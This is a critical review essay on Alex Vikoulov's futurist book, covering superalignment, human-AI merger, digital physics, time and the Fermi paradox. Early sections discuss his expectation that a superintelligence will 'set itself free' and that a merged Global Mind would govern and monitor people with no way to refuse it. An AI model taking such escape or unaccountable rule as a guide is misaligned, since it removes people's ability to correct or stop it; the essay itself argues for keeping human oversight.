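Vikoulov's *Superalignment* is named after a term that OpenAI popularized in 2023, when it set up a team to find ways of steering AI much smarter than people. *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (2025) divides superalignment into competence at tasks and conformity to human values. Ecstadelic Media Group names three "converging strategies" in its description of Vikoulov's book but does not explain how they work, so the 2016 essay is the best guide to two of them.

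Ethical-emotional alignment seems to continue the ideas of simulated lives and coded ethics. Control-based alignment generally means limiting what a system can do and ensuring that people can monitor, correct and stop it. Merge-based alignment corresponds to the earlier proposal to link people and AGIs until they form one mind with shared interests.

Vikoulov's argument depends mostly on the merger, because in 2016 he expected any superintelligence to "set itself free" sooner or later. His own estimate of the speed of thought creates a problem for this argument. If digital thinking is a million times faster than biological thinking, the machine part of a merged mind does more than eleven days of thinking while the biological part thinks for one second. The human part would learn of most decisions long after the machine part had acted on them.

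A slower human could still be in charge of a faster machine, just as a slow owner can employ quick staff and the drives for food and safety direct a much cleverer cortex. But this works only if the machine reliably serves the human. Ensuring that is the alignment problem, so merging humans with machines does not remove the need to solve it.

Vikoulov would eventually replace the entire biological part, so there would be no slow half left to ignore. Safety would then depend on whether a person accelerated a millionfold keeps their original values. Alexey Turchin's *First human upload as AI Nanny* treats a human upload as an intrinsically safe form of AI but still identifies many ways it could fail. In the EcstadelicNET essay, Vikoulov expects values based on ego or possessions to be "transformed beyond recognition". That might be an improvement, but people may disagree about which of their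 values are merely ego, and he considers even self-preservation inessential for an AGI with a backup.

Vikoulov takes comfort in the fact that many-celled organisms did not drive out single-celled ones. The mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies most of its energy, is a closer parallel to merging with machines. Its ancestors were free-living bacteria that began living inside a larger cell well over a billion years ago. Merging preserved them, and they have been very successful since, but they lost their independence. Human mitochondria keep only 37 genes of their own and cannot live outside the cell.

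The order of events is a further problem. Vikoulov predicts AGI around 2030 and the Syntellect around 2045, so people would live beside unmerged AGIs for about fifteen years, and merging could not make those machines safe before then. Merging also does not protect people who decline it. Vikoulov describes AGIs as "mind children" that people will find increasingly hard to understand and control. He expects some people to retire under their care while only "the bravest and youngest at heart" join them.

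In *Redefining Superalignment*, Yi Zeng and colleagues (2025) also hope for a shared future, in which people and AI adjust their values to each other, and they want machines to develop empathy and self-understanding. But they combine this with outside oversight in which people make the final decisions. Humans and machines remain separate, so one can still correct the other, a safeguard that would be lost in a complete merger.

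### Who would govern?

Vikoulov's political forecast follows from the merger. He says that by mid-century people probably won't need a world government, because the Global Mind "will govern our civilization". In the 2016 essay he adds that it would "closely monitor us for our own sake".

The British government takes nearly the opposite position. On 30 November 2026, in the Prime Minister's Office statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, though no such agreement exists yet. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction.

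Vikoulov could answer that humans would still be in control because enhanced humans belong to the Global Mind. That depends on what they could do inside it. Citizens of a democracy can vote out a government, and courts can overrule one, but Vikoulov describes no way for members of the Global Mind to refuse a decision. Nor does he describe one for people outside it, whom it would also govern.

### The dates and how they stand

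| Forecast | Date | How Vikoulov presents it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulators good enough to train AGIs | about 2026 | His own suggestion in 2016, "within a decade or so" |
| AGI | 2029 or 2030 | Ray Kurzweil's date, later that of "some futurists" |
| First successful mind uploads | by 2030 | The projection of "some futurists" |
| Posthumanism replaces transhumanism | around 2035 | His own forecast |
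| The Syntellect | around 2045 | His own forecast, if the exponential trend in information technology continues |
| Billions of people move to digital minds | by mid-century | His own forecast |

Vikoulov bases the later dates on "exponential evolution", the rule that evolution always speeds up, which he also calls the "Universal Evolutionary Doubling Algorithm". The idea closely resembles Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which Kurzweil supports with graphs in which the gaps between milestones, from the first life to the computer, shrink steadily towards the present.

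Critics object that people choose such milestones with hindsight. Suppose a chronicler lists great events from a billion years ago, a hundred million, ten million, one million and so on. Each gap is a tenth of the previous one, so history seems to accelerate towards a climax today. The pattern may show only that the chronicler recorded the recent past in finer detail. Someone who did the same in 1900 would have placed the climax in 1900. Kurzweil answered by combining fifteen lists from different sources, but their compilers were also looking back from roughly the same date.

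Even truly exponential growth does not determine a date, because a quantity that doubles every two years has no special year when its pattern of growth changes. To derive 2045, Vikoulov would have to say what level the quantity must reach, and he gives no value for the Syntellect's threshold. The year comes from Kurzweil, who chose it because he expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

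The AGI forecast has held up best. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives "minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). Others expect a longer wait. The researcher Ege Erdil gives a median estimate of 2040 for full automation (Dwarkesh Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, November 2026).

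Vikoulov wrote in January 2026 that AI had already become a "cognitive co-actor", which fairly describes how many people now work with it. His 2016 test for AGI is stricter. It requires "a wide variety of emotions", and success at mathematics cannot show whether a machine has any.

Brain-computer interfaces are useful but remain far from an exocortex. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), Nicholas Card and colleagues describe placing 256 electrodes in the brain of a man with motor neurone disease. The system turned his attempts to speak into text at about 32 words a minute, with up to 97.5 per cent of the words correct. This helped him greatly, because he could barely make himself understood, but it is slower than ordinary speech. The implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink has 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain.

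Brain emulation is further behind. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) mapped the wiring of all 139,255 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a simplified simulation from that wiring and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. A human brain has more than 600,000 times as many neurons, and a wiring map leaves out much of how each neuron behaves. Nobody has built the human brain simulators that Vikoulov thought possible by about now, or uploaded a person.

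First uploads by 2030 therefore look very unlikely, unless AI speeds up neuroscience far more than it has so far. Chalmers takes uploading seriously, but in Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?* he expects such questions to become practical "sometime in the next century or so". Vikoulov's mid-century date is tight even on his own account. If replacing a brain takes at least two decades, billions of people would have to begin by about 2030 to finish by 2050. Implants can already do the work of some lost cells in the eye and ear, but no surgeon has begun to replace a living person's cortex neuron by neuron.

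## Information, consciousness, time and the fate of the universe

Vikoulov accepts digital physics, the view that the physical world fundamentally consists of information or computation. This allows him to treat the first cells as computers and the last stage of evolution as a universal mind. He tells the history of digital physics in an excerpt from the book. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed measuring information in bits, each a choice between 0 and 1. In 1967 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse suggested that the universe runs on a grid of cells that change state by simple rules, and Edward Fredkin developed the same idea. In 1989 the physicist John Archibald Wheeler coined the phrase "it from bit", meaning that every particle, field and even space-time itself derives its existence from the answers to yes-or-no questions.

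### Three claims about information

Vikoulov runs together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Physicists can describe the world as information.
2. The world consists of information.
3. The world is a computation that a mind runs.

Physicists can write down the result of any measurement as a string of bits, and they use information theory to study black holes and quantum computers. This doesn't imply that the world consists of bits, just as describing a football match in bits doesn't imply that the match consists of them.

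Some physicists think that the world consists of information. In *An Oxford Physicist Is Shaking Up Our Understanding of Reality*, Vedral writes that "it's all about quantum information". In another excerpt, *The Omega Hypercomputer*, Vikoulov argues that information makes up reality rather than only describing it. He reasons that if energy is simply energy, people know only how it behaves, but if it consists of information, they also know what it is. This replaces the question of what energy is with the question of what information is. Vikoulov loosely defines information as "that which can distinguish one thing from another", which seems to require things that already exist.

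He also writes the relation as I = E = mc², where I is information. This cannot be right as it stands, because information and energy are different quantities. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, but at a hundredth of that absolute temperature the minimum is a hundred times smaller, so a bit has no fixed amount of energy.

The claim about a mind needs much more support. Vikoulov says that in a world of bits "physics is exactly the same as a simulation of physics". McCabe (2005) argues that a digital simulation is only a physical process in a computer's parts and doesn't bring the simulated system into existence. Vikoulov could answer that a simulated storm wets the simulated people in it, but that assumes simulated people can have experiences, which McCabe denies.

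Vikoulov then argues that "information integration" generates the universe, that the universe is therefore a conscious state, and that conscious states exist only in minds. Even if Tononi's integrated information theory is correct, a universe full of information need not be integrated in the way the theory requires. The theory's exclusion rule would also mean that a conscious universe could not contain conscious people.

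Physicists can work on information without taking this last step. Aaronson's *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation* describes a meeting on computation and fundamental physics where the question of whether the universe is a simulation "barely" came up. Leonard Susskind, whom Vikoulov lists among the supporters of a world made of information, attended the meeting.

### Patterns as evidence

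Vikoulov lists 40 features of the world that he thinks point to a computation. One is the speed of light, which he compares to the limit on a network that can transmit only one pixel per cycle. He notes that the Planck length divided by the Planck time gives about 300,000 kilometres a second. This is true by definition, because physicists define the Planck time as the time light takes to cross a Planck length. No experiment has shown that space has pixels of any size.

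The number 496 is a better example because there is some real mathematics behind it. Vikoulov calls it the "M-number", compares it to the golden ratio, and says that it often turns up in descriptions of nature. It is a perfect number, which means that it equals the sum of its proper divisors:

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 31 + 62 + 124 + 248 = 496

It also matters in string theory, an unconfirmed theory in which particles are tiny vibrating strings. In 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz found that a ten-dimensional version of the theory avoids a mathematical inconsistency only if its symmetry group has dimension 496. One suitable group combines two copies of a group called E8, each of dimension 248, for a total of 496. Another, SO(32), consists of the rotations of a 32-dimensional space.

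The second group explains much of the coincidence. Each pair of axes defines a plane in which the space can rotate, and 32 axes make 32 × 31 ÷ 2 = 496 pairs. Euclid proved that 2ᵖ⁻¹ × (2ᵖ − 1) is a perfect number whenever 2ᵖ − 1 is prime, and p = 5 gives 16 × 31, which is also 496. The number of pairs among any 32 objects is therefore perfect. The 28 pairs among 8 objects also make a perfect number, and a standard set of dominoes has 28 tiles.

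There may be more connections between perfect numbers and string theory. *Mersenne primes, polygonal anomalies and string theory classification* (1999) points to a significant role for these numbers in the theory and suggests using them to classify its consistent versions. That would be a discovery about string theory, and about nature only if experiments confirmed the theory. It still wouldn't reveal a programmer, because 16 × 31 equals 496 with or without one. Vikoulov also doesn't estimate how often a number with so many notable properties should turn up by chance. In *The Numerology of the Beast* (2004), a Harvard mathematician makes the general point that the magic in mathematics lies in the relations between numbers, "not in special numbers like 7 or 28".

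### Does a measurement need a mind?

Vikoulov's own philosophy goes further than digital physics. He calls it Experiential Realism and defines it in the glossary as the view that the objective world consists entirely of conscious agents and their experiences. In this view, tables and electrons are how these agents appear to one another. Elsewhere he pictures the agents as a Russian doll, "conscious minds within larger minds".

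Vikoulov says he prefers the name "Experiential Realism" for what the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman calls "Conscious Realism". In *Objects of Consciousness*, Hoffman and Chetan Prakash develop a mathematical version that gives each agent a set of possible experiences, a set of possible actions, and rules for the probability of moving from one to the other. They then study how objects and space-time might emerge from the interactions of many agents. The model is precise, but the same mathematics could describe a thermostat. Hoffman and Prakash assume that the states are experiences, so the model's success could not by itself show that the world consists of experience.

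Vikoulov claims that most philosophers now regard consciousness as fundamental. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 52 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and about 7 per cent favoured idealism about the external world. He therefore cannot cite a consensus to support his view, although it could still be true.

Vikoulov also appeals to quantum physics through the Mental Universe Hypothesis, which he takes from a short 2005 essay by the physicist Richard Conn Henry in *Nature*. As Vikoulov presents it, particles do not exist independently of observation, and observation consists of what a mind perceives, so the universe may be "entirely mental".

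The premise about particles is too strong. *Objects of Consciousness* favors the conclusion, but says only that, under "certain interpretations" of quantum theory, an unobserved object's changeable properties lack definite values. An electron may have no definite position before a measurement, but it has the same charge throughout.

The argument also uses "observation" in two senses. In physics, an observation can be any interaction that leaves a record, while in ordinary life it means somebody notices something. When particles pass one at a time through a barrier with two slits, their hits build up into bands, as if a wave had gone through both. If a detector records which slit each particle used, the bands disappear, even if nobody reads the record.

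The bands can fade without a detector. In 2004 Lucia Hackermüller and colleagues sent large carbon molecules through a device that produces such bands and heated the molecules with a laser. The hot molecules gave off light, which carried information about their positions into the surroundings, and the bands faded although nobody looked at the light. Physicists call this loss of interference decoherence.

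Vikoulov replies that decoherence doesn't solve the measurement problem and that a conscious "chooser" must still bring about one result. He is right about the problem, because decoherence explains why the bands vanish but not why an experimenter finds one particular outcome. But several proposed solutions need no chooser. In the many-worlds interpretation every outcome occurs, in pilot-wave theory particles always have positions, and in spontaneous-collapse theories the quantum state collapses at random. The physicist Eugene Wigner once defended a role for consciousness but later abandoned the idea, though no experiment has ruled it out. Even on Wigner's earlier view, minds would act on a quantum state that was already there, so the universe would not be entirely mental.

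Wheeler's writing also gives little support for the chooser. Vikoulov (2018), in *The Physics of Information*, reads him as requiring "the act of conscious observation". Di Biase, who also connects Wheeler's idea with consciousness, quotes more of the "it from bit" passage, including the phrases "apparatus-elicited answers" and "equipment-evoked responses", which Vikoulov's quotation leaves out. In his earlier essay "Law Without Law", Wheeler wrote that consciousness has nothing to do with the quantum process.

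### Can consciousness be both basic and made of information?

In the synopsis, Vikoulov says that everything, including consciousness, is information, which would make information more basic than consciousness. But in the glossary he says that consciousness is fundamental. In *The Alpha Point vs the Omega Point*, adapted from a later e-book, he also says that information needs consciousness to give it meaning, which makes consciousness more basic.

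Vikoulov writes on EcstadelicNET that consciousness and information are "two sides of the same ontological coin". He holds that a "local" mind, such as a person's, emerges from the way a system is organised, while universal consciousness was always there. This is a respectable position. Spinoza held that mind and matter are two aspects of one substance, and Chalmers has suggested that information might have both a physical and an experiential aspect. But if consciousness and information are two aspects of the same thing, neither reduces to the other, so Vikoulov has to give up his statement that consciousness "boils down to" information.

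If consciousness is fundamental, Vikoulov must also explain how one universal consciousness divides into billions of minds that cannot feel one another's pain. The claim also changes what the Syntellect would be. If consciousness is already everywhere, crossing the threshold could only organise it into a new self, not create it, and the claim doesn't help us find out when that happens.

### The D-Theory of Time

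Vikoulov's theory of time gives the conscious observer an even larger role. Presentists hold that only the present exists, while eternalists hold that past and future events are just as real. In 1908 the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart argued that time is unreal. He examined three ways of ordering events: as past, present and future (the A-series), as earlier and later (the B-series), and as a sequence without a direction (the C-series). In the excerpt *Digital Presentism*, Vikoulov adds a D-series and concludes that reality is "not temporal, it's digital".

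In D-Theory, possible pasts and futures exist as qubits, units of quantum information that can combine 0 and 1. An observer's experience turns some of these possibilities into definite bits, and those bits are the present. Vikoulov compares this to streaming music that the listener's mind is also composing. In the glossary, he adds that a computation continually works out the "most optimal timeline" from the present, while the Omega Singularity, the final state of the universe, projects that timeline backwards. He doesn't explain there what makes a timeline optimal.

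Vikoulov calls the past "editable" because memories can change. But someone who falsely remembers posting a letter still has not posted it. Unreliable memories limit what people know about the past and are not evidence that the past itself is unsettled.

Any theory that privileges the present also has to deal with relativity, in which observers moving differently disagree about which distant events are happening now. Vikoulov proposes that the universe has limited computing capacity, so that an object moving fast through space has less left for time and its clock slows. This describes a known effect neatly but doesn't settle whose "now" is the real one. It also fits badly with the symmetry of the effect. If two spaceships pass each other at constant speed, each crew finds that the other's clock is slow, and a shared capacity cannot make both clocks the slower one. Vikoulov seems to want to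 give every observer a separate present, but he then has to explain how these presents fit into one world. In *Memoro ergo sum*, Capurso also combines presentism with quantum information, but derives the time that a particle experiences from explicit postulates.

For influences from the future, Vikoulov relies on three kinds of evidence:

- **Quantum eraser experiments.** An experimenter records where one particle lands and later chooses how to measure its partner. The full set of landing places looks the same whatever the choice. Bands appear only when the experimenter sorts the old records by the partner's results, so the later choice has not altered any record.
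- **Leifer and Pusey's work of 2017.** Matthew Leifer and Matthew Pusey showed that backward influences follow from certain assumptions, including a particular kind of symmetry in time. They did not show that the assumptions are true.
- **Daryl Bem's psychology experiments.** Vikoulov calls this evidence "rigorous". Bem reported in 2011 that people could guess slightly better than chance where a computer would later place a picture. Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues (2023) repeated that test with more than 2,000 people and found 49.89 per cent correct guesses, where chance is 50.

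In January 2025 Vikoulov restated D-Theory in a separate e-book. Ecstadelic Media's press release, *Temporal Mechanics* (2025), describes time as a "multidimensional construct" that both physical and cognitive processes influence. It promises mathematical formalism and experimental data but names no experiment whose result would differ if D-Theory were false. The Lifeboat Foundation goes further and asks whether quantum computers could use the theory to "reshape the flow of time".

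Vikoulov makes one prediction he calls "outrageous", that time travel to the past is possible. But he adds that travellers could not affect their own past and that any message from the future would be "insulated", so a lack of visitors and messages would not be evidence for or against the prediction. Another claim, on EcstadelicNET, is that time has no direction without observers. Yet uranium in the oldest crystals on Earth was turning into lead billions of years before there were brains. If Vikoulov replies that later observers gave those crystals their history, no ancient object could be evidence against the claim.

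### Simulated universes and Bostrom's argument

Vikoulov expects that after the Syntellect awakens, civilisations will move into virtual worlds of their own design. He suggests that this is how the multiverse produces new universes, and that ours is "most probably no exception".

His best-known support is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of these propositions is true:

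1. Humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage.
2. Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history.
3. People are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The reasoning is mostly arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of civilisations like ours that become posthuman, *i* the share of those that simulate their ancestors, and *n* the average number of simulations each of these runs. If simulated histories contain about as many people as real ones, the share of people who are simulated is *pin* ÷ (*pin* + 1). If *p* is a tenth, *i* a hundredth and *n* a million, *pin* is 1,000 and 99.9 per cent of people are simulated. If *p* is instead one in ten million, *pin* is 0.001 and only about 0.1 per cent are. We cannot tell from the argument which numbers are right. It also assumes that a computer could produce conscious people,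 so McCabe would reject it whatever the numbers.

Of the three propositions in Bostrom's simulation argument, Vikoulov presents only one in *The Omega Hypercomputer*, that people live in a simulation. He quotes the journalist John Tierney, who called it "almost a mathematical certainty" given a reasonable assumption, and the scientist Rich Terrile, who thought the alternative extraordinarily unlikely. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a figure, and says that many people who find one of the three propositions obvious are overconfident.

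Bostrom also undermines the search for pixels, because he thinks advanced simulators would hardly waste computing power on a uniform grid across the observable universe when they could fill in details as people looked. His simulators are a civilisation with computers, so even if he is right about them, his argument would not support the existence of a universal mind. Vikoulov partly recognises this in *The Alpha Point vs the Omega Point*, where he ranks ordinary simulation below his own alternative, in which the Omega Singularity projects the world from within a mind.

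### Theogenesis and the pull of the future

In Ecstadelic Media's *Theogenesis*, Vikoulov expects the networked mind of the infomorphs to become divine and approach omnipresence, omniscience and omnipotence. He calls himself agnostic there "for all logical and practical purposes", but in the book's argument for "Digital Pantheism" he declares God's existence "a factual and logical necessity". This leaves unclear whether God is something people may build or something that must already exist. Vikoulov usually answers that God is both, because the Omega Singularity lies at the end of time and projects every timeline from there.

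A mind the size of the universe faces physical obstacles. In *Fermi Paradox*, Vikoulov hopes that quantum entanglement will allow instant communication. But two people measuring a pair of entangled particles each see only random results, and they can discover the correlation only by comparing those results through an ordinary channel. The expansion of the universe is a worse problem, because it has already carried roughly 95 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe beyond the reach of any signal sent today. Vikoulov accepts in the same excerpt that the expansion is accelerating, yet he relies on the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory requires the universe to stop expanding and collapse.

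The Omega Singularity is also supposed to pull life towards complexity, and biologists have looked for the bias such a pull might produce. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück found that bacteria resistant to a virus had acquired their resistance by chance before they were exposed to it. Daniel McShea compared the backbones of mammals with those of their ancestors and found no general tendency towards greater complexity.

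The most complex organisms today are more complex than any that lived three billion years ago. Stephen Jay Gould explained this without assuming that evolution has a goal. Life began close to the simplest form possible, so it had far more room to become more complex than to become simpler. Bacteria have stayed simple and still vastly outnumber animals.

Vikoulov says that the attractor "orchestrates" natural selection. But if selection works as biologists describe, the attractor explains nothing further. His belief that consciousness is fundamental does not require an attractor either. In *Bernardo Kastrup, Richard Watson, and Mike Levin conversation 1*, the idealist Kastrup holds that experience existed from the beginning, yet he accepts that ordinary evolution accounts for higher mental functions.

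### Where are the other minds?

If evolution leads everywhere to syntellects, we should see some sign of them. The conflict between high estimates of alien life and the lack of evidence for it is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. Vikoulov says that even the most conservative estimates give at least 1,000 advanced civilisations in our galaxy, and that one of them could have colonised it in 5 to 50 million years. That minimum is not conservative, because Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed in 2018 that, given how little anyone knows about the origin of life, there is a good chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. The paradox may therefore need no exotic solution.

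Vikoulov starts from John Smart's transcension hypothesis, which Williams (2022), in *Episode 3 The Transcension Hypothesis*, traces to a paper Smart wrote in 2002. Smart reasons that civilisations keep doing more with less space, time, energy and matter, until they live in something like a black hole. He predicts that a civilisation's radio signals should reliably stop once it reaches that stage, which astronomers could check. *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026) is one recent defence of the idea. The idea's weakness is that it has to hold for practically every civilisation, since a single one that kept spreading could fill the galaxy.

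In the Chrysalis Conjecture, Vikoulov proposes that each young civilisation grows up in a "dimensional cocoon" where it cannot see the others, and meets them only after becoming a syntellect. He places the aliens in the extra dimensions of string theory, one of which he calls "phase space". In string theory, however, the extra dimensions are directions in space, usually curled up far smaller than an atom, not parallel worlds with room for inhabitants. He also expects our descendants to fill the rest of the universe with intelligence. If they can do that after the Syntellect awakens, older civilisations could have done it too, and the cocoon no longer explains why we see no sign of them.

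Vikoulov makes a prediction here that evidence could contradict, which he does not do in D-Theory. He predicts that the rest of the universe will look lifeless until the Syntellect emerges. A confirmed signal from another star before then, or perhaps a living microbe on Mars, would count against him. Continued silence would be only weak evidence for his view, because astronomers would also hear nothing if intelligent life were very rare.
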